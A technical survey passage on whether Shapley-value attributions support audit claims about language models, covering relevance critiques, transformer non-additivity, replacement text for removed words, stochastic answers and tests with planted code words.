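With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations detect a real effect 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. With ten such inputs, meeting the same standard takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The test is reliable because every evaluation falls in the region of interest, and a rise found at one point cannot cancel a fall at another.

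Text has no obvious *L*, but an auditor can often list the changes that matter. To test whether a screening tool's answer depends on an applicant's stated age, the auditor could score 63 prompts, one for each age from 18 to 80. Identical scores would prove that the answer doesn't depend on stated age for this applicant and these ages, which no Shapley value could prove.

### Credit for an input the answer did not need

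Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values by a standard from logic. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is an *abductive explanation* if removing any input from it would make it insufficient. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

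One of their examples has three inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 + (1 - x_1)\,x_3$$

The first input acts as a switch. When x1 is 1 the output copies x2, and when x1 is 0 it copies x3. The case to explain is (1, 0, 1), with an output of 0. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantees that output, so x3 is irrelevant. With all eight combinations equally likely, the scores are:

| Inputs present | Average output |
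|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 3/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| All | 0 |

The Shapley values are −1/4 for x1, −3/8 for x2 and 1/8 for x3. The irrelevant input, x3, gets credit because it raises the average by 1/4 whenever it joins before the switch, x1. The opposite mistake occurs at (1, 1, 1), where x1 is relevant because it forms an abductive explanation together with x2, but its Shapley value is zero.

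Ranking inputs by their Shapley values can also mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function and a case in which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. The inputs in the switch example are independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree and the copied-input problem from the first section does not arise.

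The same problem occurs in models with numerical outputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small regression tree that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. For the case (1, 1), the value of x1 alone determines the output, yet x1 gets a Shapley value of zero and x2 gets 1/4. The scores of the coalitions ∅, {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2} are 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, which are the scores of the two-player game above divided by four and then increased by 3/4. A later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), includes a version for a continuous function with a bounded rate of change, so the result does not depend on abrupt jumps in the output.

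### Is relevance the right standard?

The obvious reply is that Shapley values measure a different kind of importance. They average over what the model does when some inputs are unknown, and when the switch is unknown, x3 does affect the output. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a similar objection to earlier criticisms, that some tools are meant to rank features by importance, not to select the relevant ones. They answer that early work on Shapley explanations said any feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

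Which side is right depends on what the auditor is claiming. A lender's model might look at postcodes only when an applicant has no credit history. For an applicant who has one, the postcode could still have a nonzero Shapley value. It would then be true that the model can use postcodes, but false that it used the postcode in this decision. Someone auditing a single answer is usually making the second kind of claim, and the switch example shows that a nonzero Shapley value alone does not establish it.

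Relevance also has drawbacks. It doesn't measure how much an input matters, and a single far-fetched combination of inputs can be enough to make an input relevant. It is also nearly useless for language models. If any text may stand in for a missing piece of a prompt, that text may include an instruction to give a different answer. For a model that follows such instructions, only the whole prompt guarantees the answer, so every piece is relevant.

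### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function, which they blame for the problem. Their new value function gives a coalition of features a score of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the auditor chooses how large a difference counts as a change in the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that an input gets zero credit under this rule exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding an input to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no input can lower the score. With no negative effects to cancel positive ones, an input's average effect is zero only if every one of its effects is zero.

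In the switch example, x1 and x2 now get half the credit each at (1, 0, 1), and x3 gets none. At (1, 1, 1), x2 together with either x1 or x3 is sufficient. This is Shapley's glove market again, with x2 as the only left glove, so x2 gets two thirds of the credit and x1 and x3 get a sixth each.

Computing the corrected values is NP-hard even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected values from random orderings of the features. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a recorded sample of inputs, so zero credit no longer rules out a counterexample outside that sample.

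Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap between the top five features from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but fair for many of the others. One would expect two different games to produce different rankings, and the disagreement doesn't show which ranking an auditor should prefer.

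Another change, which takes less computation, keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no score for whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in total, SHAP produced 43 mismatches in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and the modified version produced none. The change would not help with the switch, because the switch's output is already yes or no.

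If absent pieces of a prompt may contain anything, the repaired game gives every piece the same credit, 1/*n*. An auditor could get more useful credits by allowing only one replacement, such as a blank. A coalition would then be sufficient if the answer stayed the same whichever of the other pieces were blank. With 14 blocks, the auditor could identify the sufficient coalitions from the 16,384 scores already saved.

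### Transformers are not additive

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection specific to the architecture of language models. In an additive model, each token has a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and the score is a constant plus the sum of the weights. The paper proves that a transformer cannot compute such a function, except in trivial cases where the score is constant or depends only on the first token.

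The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that sum to one. Every copy of the word has the same vector, so the average is that vector too, however many copies there are. The vectors are still identical after the first layer, so the same argument applies to every later layer, and the output stays the same as copies are added. An additive model's output would change with each copy by the weight it gives "perfect", so the two models can agree only if that weight is zero.

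The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each token. With that information, a model could in theory tell one copy of a word from five, though Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of reasonable size could learn to undo the averaging. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, on artificial texts whose log-odds were a sum of word weights. Even with position information, these models gave almost constant outputs for repeated words, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum well.

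The proof also requires the coalitions' texts to differ in length. If a placeholder of equal length replaces each absent piece, every coalition has the same number of tokens. A transformer that averages the tokens evenly is then additive over the coalitions, because each token has the same weight in every coalition.

The Shapley value is defined for every game, additive or not, and its axioms don't require the credits to predict the score of a smaller coalition. Leemann and colleagues treat Shapley values as an implicit additive model, in which removing a token with a credit of φ should lower the score by φ. Reading credits that way gives wrong predictions for transformers. For example, if "perfect" scores 2 however often it appears and an empty text scores 0, then each word in "perfect perfect" gets a credit of 1. This is a reasonable way to divide the score between two interchangeable words,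 but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one of them, which leaves the score at 2, not 1.

Leemann and colleagues' own explanation method, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value *v* and an importance *s*:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The score is an average of the values, weighted by importance, which is close to what attention does. SLALOM predicted the new score after the deletion of up to ten random tokens from a text with up to 70% less error than the nearest competitor. Another deletion test, on film reviews, used only the order of the credits and not their size, and SHAP tied with SLALOM for the best average result. The theorem thus undermines forecasts made by subtracting credits, but it is a much weaker objection to using credits to decide which words to try deleting first.

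### When it is safe to discard an input

The uniqueness theorem, the best-known result in favour of Shapley values, settles how to divide the credit once someone has accepted the axioms and chosen a game. It does not address relevance or what happens when an input changes. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) provides a guarantee that is more useful to an auditor. Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small, and the paper examines when this is sound.

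Discarding inputs whose Shapley values are small across the data, as people usually do, is not safe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs, in which all the data points lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring clearly varies with the first input, but that input's marginal Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. Computing marginal Shapley values involves mixing inputs from different cases, and many of the mixtures fall off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs off the ring so that the effects cancel at every point on it.

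Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if an input's marginal Shapley value is zero for every combination of values that the inputs can take separately, including combinations that never occur together, then the model does not depend on that input for any of those combinations. This value is an average of scores with the input present minus an average with it absent. The second average cannot depend on the input's value, so if the difference is always zero, the first cannot depend on it either. The hard part of the proof is showing that the first average loses no information about the model, so the model itself cannot depend on the input.

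Létoffé and colleagues' regression tree shows why an auditor needs to check all the combinations of feature values. The credit of x1 is 1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0), but it is zero at both (1, 1) and (0, 1), so an auditor who looked only at cases with x2 = 1 would never see it change.

Real credits are rarely exactly zero, so there is also an approximate version. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and there are *d* inputs. If an input's average absolute credit over the mixed cases is at most ε, some function *g* that ignores the input satisfies

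$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon$$

The average in this formula also includes the mixed cases. The auditor produces them by shuffling each column of the data table separately, and uses the shuffled rows both as cases and as references. A version of the bound with an extra term for the finite sample applies to Kernel SHAP, even when its estimates are not close to the exact values.

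Because of the factor *d*², the bound is useful only when the average credit is very small. With ten inputs and an average credit of 0.0001, the mean squared difference is below 0.01, which means a typical difference of about 0.1 in the output. Always guessing 0.5 would keep the mean squared difference at or below 0.25, so the bound is uninformative once *d*²ε reaches 0.25, which happens at an average credit of 0.0025 for ten inputs and about 0.0001 for 49. A small average over shuffled rows could also hide a large difference on real rows if the real combinations of inputs are rare among the shuffled ones.

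The theorem applies to a population of inputs, not to a single prompt. It could still suit a language model that uses the same prompt template for every case, such as a screening prompt with ten fields, because an auditor could shuffle the values of those fields between applicants.

### Guarantees for single-reference values

Chen and Guo defend Shapley values for financial text by asking whether they respect things a finance expert would expect. They prove that single-reference values meet several such conditions, including these:

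- If a word scores at least as high as its reference in every context, its credit is not negative.
- If one word scores at least as high as another in the same place in every context, its credit there is at least as high.
- If including word A and leaving out word B always scores at least as high as the reverse, A's credit is at least as high as B's.
- If a word raises one model's score at least as much as another model's in every context, its credit is at least as high in the first model.

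All four comparisons hold because a Shapley value is an average with positive weights. No such relation holds between one word's credit in one model and a different word's credit in another.

The FinBERT sentence about strong earnings illustrates the second condition. When Chen and Guo replaced "strong" with "stable", the credit for that position fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The credit for "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34, even though that word had not changed.

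An auditor needs the reverse inference, from credits to behaviour, which the theorems do not justify. The word "good" in "not good" had a positive credit even though it lowered the score of the full prompt. A negative credit proves only that the word gives a lower score than its reference in at least one context.

Chen and Guo sometimes go further. In one sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" received a credit of 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. Citing their third condition, they conclude that gross margin is significantly more important for Tesla, and they explain this by the company's expansion. The credits describe FinBERT's response to one sentence and one reference. They are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it, even for FinBERT.

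The classification example is better evidence because it includes every score. BART-Large-MNLI, a language model that can sort text into categories, estimated the probability that a company belongs to the technology sector. The probability was 0.24 for "a leading marketplace", 0.82 with "AI" added, 0.05 with "lending" added and 0.56 with both. "AI" adds 0.58 without "lending" and 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is about 0.55 and is a good summary of its effect in either context. The Shapley value alone doesn't show that the two effects are similar; a reader needs the four scores to see that.

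### Which audit claims the theorems support

| Result | What it supports | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player cancellation | – | Non-reliance from zero credit; the effect of removing an input |
| Impossibility theorem | – | Reliance, non-reliance and direction for small changes to an input |
| Credit for irrelevant inputs | – | Reliance in this particular answer; ranking |
| Repaired value function | Reliance and non-reliance, in the sense of relevance | – |
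| Transformer non-additivity | – | Forecasting a score by subtracting credits |
| Safe-discarding theorem | Non-reliance over a whole set of inputs | Non-reliance from credits on real cases alone |
| Conditions for financial text | Ruling out that a word never lowers the score, if its credit is negative | Comparing different words in different models |

Of the four audit claims, ordinary Shapley values give the firmest support to reliance. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a credit of 0.3 proves that adding the input raised the score by at least 0.3 for some coalition. With a single reference, that coalition is an actual prompt the auditor can look up and read. A prompt with most of its pieces missing supports a claim about what the model can do, but it is only weak evidence for a claim about the answer the model gave.

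In the 14-block game, the saved scores give 8,192 effects for each block, one for every coalition of the other blocks. The auditor can report the smallest and largest of these effects alongside the block's credit. If the smallest is positive, the block raises the score of every coalition it joins. If both are zero, the block has no effect anywhere in the game, which a credit of zero alone does not prove.

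## What it means to remove a word from a language model's prompt

Every coalition in the 14-block game is a prompt that somebody has to write and a model has to answer. The theorems take the scores of those prompts as given, but an auditor has to produce the scores, and there is no obvious way to do that with text.

Suppose a bank's prompt contains the sentence "The applicant has never missed a payment", the model advises approving the loan, and an auditor wants to know how much credit to give "never". Deleting the word leaves "The applicant has missed a payment", which gives the model the opposite information rather than less information. The auditor could replace "never" with a placeholder or another word instead, and the choice could change how much credit "never" gets. The credit also depends on whether the players in the Shapley calculation are words or larger pieces of text, which number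 the auditor uses to represent the answer, and how the auditor handles different answers to the same prompt.

### Tokens, words, sentences or documents

Models differ in how they split a word into tokens. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one. For this reason, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses words as players. Another common practice is to compute credits for tokens and add them up for each word, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does to explain a classifier of unsafe prompts.

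Computing Shapley values for whole words generally gives different results from computing them for tokens and adding up the values within each word. Suppose the score is 1 if "Elements" and one other word are both complete, and 0 otherwise. With words as players, each word gets half the credit. If "Elements" is two tokens and the other word is one, each token gets a third, so "Elements" gets two thirds. An auditor who compared two models token by token could mistake a difference in how they split the word for a difference in how they respond to it.

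The *Owen value* avoids the problem by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. The two tokens then get a quarter each, and the word gets the same half as before. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea for questions about long documents. It computes credits for whole documents, then for sentences in the high-credit documents, and then for words in the high-credit sentences. Together with faster ways of running the model, this cut the time for token credits from hours to minutes. The shortcut would be risky with ordinary Shapley values, because a document whose effects cancel out gets a credit near zero, and the method would then skip its sentences.

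Text that isn't a player stays in every prompt and gets no credit. Qin and colleagues kept the template of their multiple-choice questions fixed, including the option letters. In Mohammadi's flight question, the largest share of credit went to a letter "B" in the instructions. A fixed template would have hidden this result.

### What stands in for the missing text

The table shows four ways to write the loan prompt without "never".

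| Replacement | Resulting sentence | What the credit compares "never" with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The applicant has missed a payment. | A missed payment |
| Placeholder | The applicant has ___ missed a payment. | A visible gap |
| Random text | The applicant has window missed a payment. | Mostly nonsense |
| Text from another model | The applicant has rarely missed a payment. | A plausible alternative |

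*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes a token by deleting it, while Enouen and colleagues replace it with a padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. Replacing the token with random text corresponds to the marginal value function, and replacing it with text that another model writes to fit the context approximates the conditional one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the removed token's position but lets any token in the vocabulary occupy it.

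Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often such replacements produce text that is unfamiliar to the model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model: a general-purpose one that follows instructions, and one they had fine-tuned to classify texts. For each version, they measured how improbable the model considered 200 ordinary sentences from film reviews, and set a threshold that 99% of the sentences fell below. They then replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold. With Kernel SHAP choosing the tokens, the shares were:

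| Replacement | General-purpose version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| Unknown-word token | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| Mask token | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Hiding tokens from the attention mechanism | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Text from an editor model (three models) | 1.7–6.4% | 0.7–0.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version are hard to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text, so the threshold may have stopped working as a detector. The figures for deletion also depend on which tokens are deleted. Only 19.9% of the sentences became unfamiliar to the general-purpose version when a gradient method chose the tokens. A model can also still give a sensible answer to unfamiliar text. Even so, auditors mostly deal with general-purpose models, and nearly every sentence with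 a placeholder was abnormal for the general-purpose version tested here.

The editor models avoid this problem, but they are not a neutral reference. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained them to rewrite a sentence so that it fits a different label, and used them to test attributions. With a better ranking, an editor should have to rewrite fewer tokens before the model changes its answer. For the fine-tuned version on film reviews, editors had to rewrite 44–46% of the tokens when following Kernel SHAP's ranking, the same as with a random ranking, and 32–35% with a gradient method. The search stopped at 50%. Unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain Kernel SHAP's result, because few of this version's altered sentences exceeded the threshold. Sampling error may have contributed. The researchers also rescaled the credits for the two competing answers before subtracting them, so the ranking was not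 based on the plain difference between the two scores.

### SHAP against activation patching

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) blame unfamiliar prompts for SHAP's poor performance in their test. They gave Gemma2-2B-chat pairs of statements that differed in a few words and asked which one was illogical. They then checked whether the differing words received higher average credit than the rest, both in the original illogical statement and after replacing it with the logical one.

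Their alternative to SHAP was *activation patching*, which runs the model on the original text and then on the same text with the critical words swapped. It then repeats the second run with the model's internal state at one token and one layer copied from the first. If this restores the original answer, that internal state carried the relevant information. Patching gave the critical words more importance in nearly 95% of cases. For SHAP, Yeo and colleagues report 12% of the swapped cases and 50% of "both". They don't make clear how these two figures fit together, but both are far below 95%.

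However, the comparison favours patching. Patching compares two runs that differ only in the critical words, so any difference it finds must come from those words, whereas SHAP starts with no information about which words matter. The researchers also didn't vary SHAP's replacement text, so they can't show that unfamiliar prompts caused its low score.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about corrupted inputs. Adding random noise to the model's internal representations of the critical words made both answers about equally probable, while replacing those words with other real words reversed which answer was more probable. The noise seems to have damaged the model's ability to do the task instead of removing one piece of information.

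### Random words against plausible ones

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compares random and conditional references. In one example, a fine-tuned BERT model classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The best ranking Lu tested puts "plot" second among the words supporting that classification. To score the review without "plot" and "confusing", a language model replaced them with plausible substitutes. One resulting sentence, "practice is fun but brief", had a 0.51 probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back in that sentence cut the probability to 0.03. In this context, "plot" seems to count heavily against a negative classification, but the drop depends as much on "practice" as on "plot".

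Lu's remedy gives less weight to a substitute if the model, seeing that substitute alone, is confident about the label. Lu tested it on the small language models BERT and RoBERTa, using five datasets and 1,000 samples per explanation. The test replaced the highest-credited 10% to 50% of words with padding and measured how far the prediction moved. Reweighting always improved the result for BERT. Random substitutes did better than conditional ones on two sentiment datasets and one logical inference dataset, but reweighted conditional substitutes could outperform plain random ones at recognising a user's intent and sorting news by topic. Conditional substitutes also did better when the model that wrote them had trained on the same dataset, so these credits partly depend on a second model.

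The remedy creates a problem for audits. It multiplies the score without the word, but not the score with it, by a weight between 0 and 1. This can raise a word's credit but never lower it, so the credits generally add up to more than the total they are supposed to divide. Even a word that the model ignores can get positive credit.

### Whether a mask token is neutral

Most large language models are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it, and this training doesn't teach them that any particular token means "something is missing here". Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a mask token can still serve as a neutral reference for such models.

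Qin and colleagues say that using a mask token, which they describe as standard practice for text, removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", that is, without making the input unlike the training data. In their experiments, the mask was whichever special token the model had available. For Llama 2 it was the unknown-word token, for Llama 3 a reserved token, and for many Qwen models a padding token that also marks the end of a text. An end marker is a strange choice of neutral placeholder, because a model may have learned that the text before it is unrelated to the text after it.

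*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks fall outside a standard model's training data. This is Kumar and colleagues' objection to unrealistic inputs, applied to text. Madsen and colleagues accept an attribution as valid only if the model's training included the altered inputs. Their model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition because it was trained to restore randomly masked tokens.

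The measurements support Madsen and colleagues. In the general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, the mask and unknown-word tokens made almost every altered sentence unfamiliar to the model. This is only one small model, and larger ones may handle gaps better, but anyone who calls a replacement token neutral still bears the burden of proof.

The disagreement over whether the mask is neutral affects what Qin and colleagues can conclude from their results. They made trivial changes to the template, such as turning "Answers" into "ANSWERS", and measured the joint effects of groups of words in the question. In their illustrated cases, 60% to 80% of the larger effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. If the mask is neutral, the model's treatment of the question is unstable, but if it isn't, some of the instability may come from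 erratic responses to prompts full of special tokens. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that credits from one template hold for another.

Training on masks makes the gaps familiar to the model, but the resulting credits still aren't suitable for every claim. If a model learned to fill gaps perfectly, it would give each answer its probability given the visible text, which is the conditional value function. A piece of text could then get credit because it helps predict a hidden piece, as the copied input does in Janzing and colleagues' example. Madsen and colleagues mask one token at a time, so their attributions are left-out effects, not Shapley values.

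### Scoring a whole answer

If the answer *r* to a prompt *x* is longer than a single letter, an auditor can use the log-probability of the full text, which is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log p(r \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

When the score is the log-probability of the answer, additivity makes a word's credit for the whole answer the sum of its credits for each token. An auditor can therefore compute the word's credit for a single statement, and its credits for all the statements add up to its credit for the whole answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) also looks for the source tokens behind each token of a response, but uses a different score. The drawback of log-probability is that it applies to exact wording. If the model gives the same advice in other words when a piece of the prompt is missing, the score falls as though the advice had changed.

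Enouen and colleagues treat the words of the prompt as voters who elect an answer. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so each coalition of words produces one answer. A word's credit for an answer is roughly the chance that adding the word to a coalition changes the result to that answer. The method counts only increases, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. As a result, the credits don't satisfy efficiency, and a word that only pushes the model away from an answer gets zero credit for that answer.

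TokenSHAP needs no probabilities, so it can be used on closed models. It compares the model's answer to each coalition with its answer to the full prompt by *TF-IDF cosine similarity*, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps and gives rare words more weight. Similar wording can be a poor guide to similar meaning. With plain word counts, "The bank should approve the loan" has a similarity of 0.94 to "The bank should not approve the loan" and only 0.32 to "Yes, lend them the money".

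TokenSHAP's scores aren't quite Shapley values either. Each token's score is the average similarity for the sampled prompts that include it minus the average for those that don't. If the sample includes every coalition, this difference is the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. In Shapley's glove market, the owner of the left glove would get 60 cents instead of 67, even after the credits are rescaled to add up to a dollar. With the smallest sample the method allows, in which each prompt lacks one token, TokenSHAP ranks the tokens exactly by their left-out effects.

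Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the real words got more credit. On average, real words got 0.033 more credit than inserted ones with TokenSHAP, 0.019 more when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 more when credit was assigned at random. Random credit should produce almost no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's apparent success may come from the set-up of the test.

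### When the same prompt gets different answers

Because chatbots usually sample their replies, a coalition's score can change from one call to the next. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which Shapley axioms still hold when this happens. They left out additivity because they never combine games. The table lists their four variants and the number of model calls each needs for a prompt of ten pieces.

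| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Calls | Agreement with fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 | – |
| Stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 | Most stable |
| Sliding window of three | No | No | Yes | 64 | In between |
| Left-out effect | No | Yes | Yes | 11 | Fluctuates |

The first variant calls the model again whenever the formula needs a score. Efficiency normally holds because each intermediate coalition's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. They no longer cancel if separate calls return different scores. In a game with two pieces, if one piece alone scores 0.8 on the first call and 0.6 on the second, the sum of the credits can miss the total by 0.1. Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency and needs a tenth of the calls.

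The sliding window takes three neighbouring pieces, computes their Shapley values with everything else present, moves along by one piece, and averages the results. Naudot and colleagues use a four-piece game to show that this breaks efficiency and symmetry. Their arithmetic omits the pieces outside the window, but the conclusion stands. Following their algorithm with a window of two gives credits of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. These add to 3.25 when the total is 2, which breaks efficiency, and two interchangeable pieces get 1 and 0.75, which breaks symmetry. For an auditor, the more serious weakness is repeated information. If the applicant's age is in the first line and the date of birth in the last, no window removes both, so both can get zero credit even if the answer depends on age.

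The stored-answer variant satisfies the symmetry and dummy axioms for the recorded scores, but not for the model's underlying behaviour. Naudot and colleagues prove that a piece gets zero credit if the measured scores are the same with and without it. When answers are random, however, those scores will usually differ by chance even if the piece has no effect on the model's probabilities. Storing the answers does not prevent this, because the prompts with and without the piece are different coalitions with separate random answers.

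In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis for patients with four to ten symptoms. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was a low 0.2. Each coalition's score was the similarity between its answer and the full prompt's answer, measured with numerical representations of their meaning. Naudot and colleagues compared the other variants' credits with those of the fresh-answer variant, which they used as the exact standard. The stored-answer variant's agreement with this standard was the most stable across different numbers of symptoms. Running time grew exponentially for the fresh-answer and stored-answer variants and roughly linearly for the other two.

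This is weak evidence of accuracy, since the standard was random and a second run would not have matched the first exactly. Cosine similarity, the measure used to compare the lists of credits, can also be high when a method gets their order wrong. If the true credits are 0.12 and 0.10 and a method reverses them, the similarity is still 0.98.

### Explaining one answer or the average answer

Because a model's answers are random, an auditor can ask each prompt many times and average the scores. Naudot and colleagues note that the credits then describe the expected score instead of a single draw, and that efficiency still fails if the auditor draws new answers each time a coalition is used. Computing one average per coalition and reusing it restores efficiency. With 100 answers per coalition, the 14-block game requires 1.6 million calls.

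A loan applicant receives one answer, even if the model would answer differently on another run. Suppose the model approves the application 60% of the time with the payment record in the prompt and 20% of the time without it, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. If the auditor scores the approval rate, the record gets a credit of +0.4 because it raises the chance of approval by that much. The auditor could instead score whether a fresh answer matches the one the applicant received. The record then gets +0.4 if the applicant was approved and −0.4 if the applicant was refused, because it made refusal less likely. Averaging these credits over the answers the applicant could have received gives 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, which describes neither case.

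Each of the three numbers is correct for its own game, but none explains why this applicant fell among the 40% rather than the 60%. That was chance and can't be attributed to any part of the prompt. An auditor can truthfully say that the record made refusal less likely and that the model still refused.

Enouen and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, always choose the most likely token, which makes the scores repeatable. But if the bank's system samples its answers, the credits then explain a different system from the one the applicant dealt with. Storing answers can also make the model look less random than it is in use, as Naudot and colleagues warn. If the auditor can read the model's probabilities, scoring the probability of the answer the applicant received avoids the noise without changing how the system behaves.

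### Errors to remove or choices to declare

Some researchers treat these choices as technical problems with better and worse solutions. Lu looks for a reference that carries no information about the output, and Madsen and colleagues want to train models for which masking is a valid operation. On this view, an attribution that relies on a bad reference is wrong even if the auditor documents the reference.

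Others treat the choices as part of the question. Sarpong and Commey include them in their reporting checklist, and Naudot and colleagues present their variants as trade-offs for engineers to weigh. Chen and Guo call single-reference Shapley values a reliable tool for interpreting language models, but the conditions they prove hold for any reference, so the proofs can't show which one is right.

The second view fits most of the evidence better. Whether "never" should be compared with "rarely" or with a missed payment depends on what the auditor wants to claim, and more computation can't settle it. Even in Lu's tests, which used one standard throughout, the better kind of reference varied with the dataset. Declaring the choice of reference doesn't fix every problem, though. Calling Banzhaf values Shapley values is an error under any reference, and so is treating random variation in the model's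 answers as an effect of the prompt. A placeholder that makes nearly every prompt abnormal may define a precise game, but the resulting credits are poor evidence about how the model treats ordinary applications.

An auditor can also check how much a claim depends on the reference by computing the credit of "never" against deletion, a placeholder and several plausible words. If the credit is clearly positive each time, the claim that the model relied on the word doesn't depend on any one reference. If the results conflict, the auditor should narrow the claim to a comparison that the scores support, such as that the model favours applicants who have never missed a payment over those who have rarely missed one.

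## Tests against known causes and studies of human reviewers

A Shapley-value attribution helps an auditor only if it leads to a true conclusion about the model. For most prompts, nobody knows the true conclusion in advance, so the attribution can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore make a model respond to a cause they have chosen and check whether an attribution method finds it.

### Code words in a medical note

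Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested attributions against known causes in small *decision models*, which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing a reply. The task was to classify how urgently a patient needed care. Every note described a routine case, and the models gave "immediate" a probability below 0.02. Delaunay then added a rule to the question, telling the model to answer "immediate" if the note contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules named one word, some accepted any of two or three, and some required two together. The words of the note were the players in the Shapley calculation. The rule stayed in every prompt, so it could not receive any credit.

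The table shows how many code words were among the top one, two or three words, depending on the rule. Kernel SHAP scored up to 512 coalitions per note.

| Rule | Left-out effect | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two, both in the note | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three, all in the note | 64% | 57% | 100% |
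| Two required together | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Deleting one word at a time did badly when the code words were interchangeable, because the probability of "immediate" stayed at 0.97 or higher as long as one of the two remained. Kernel SHAP did better because it also scored notes with both words missing. This is the best evidence so far that Shapley credits can find what a language model relies on when simple deletion can't.

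The test was favourable to the method, though. It counted only cases in which the model obeyed the rule. The published obedience rates imply roughly 530 such cases, but the attribution results cover 148. The planted effect was also very large, and the scoring used the true number of code words to decide how many top-ranked words to check. An auditor would have to guess that number. Depending on the rule, Kernel SHAP assigned 12% to 25% of its positive credit to words unrelated to the rule.

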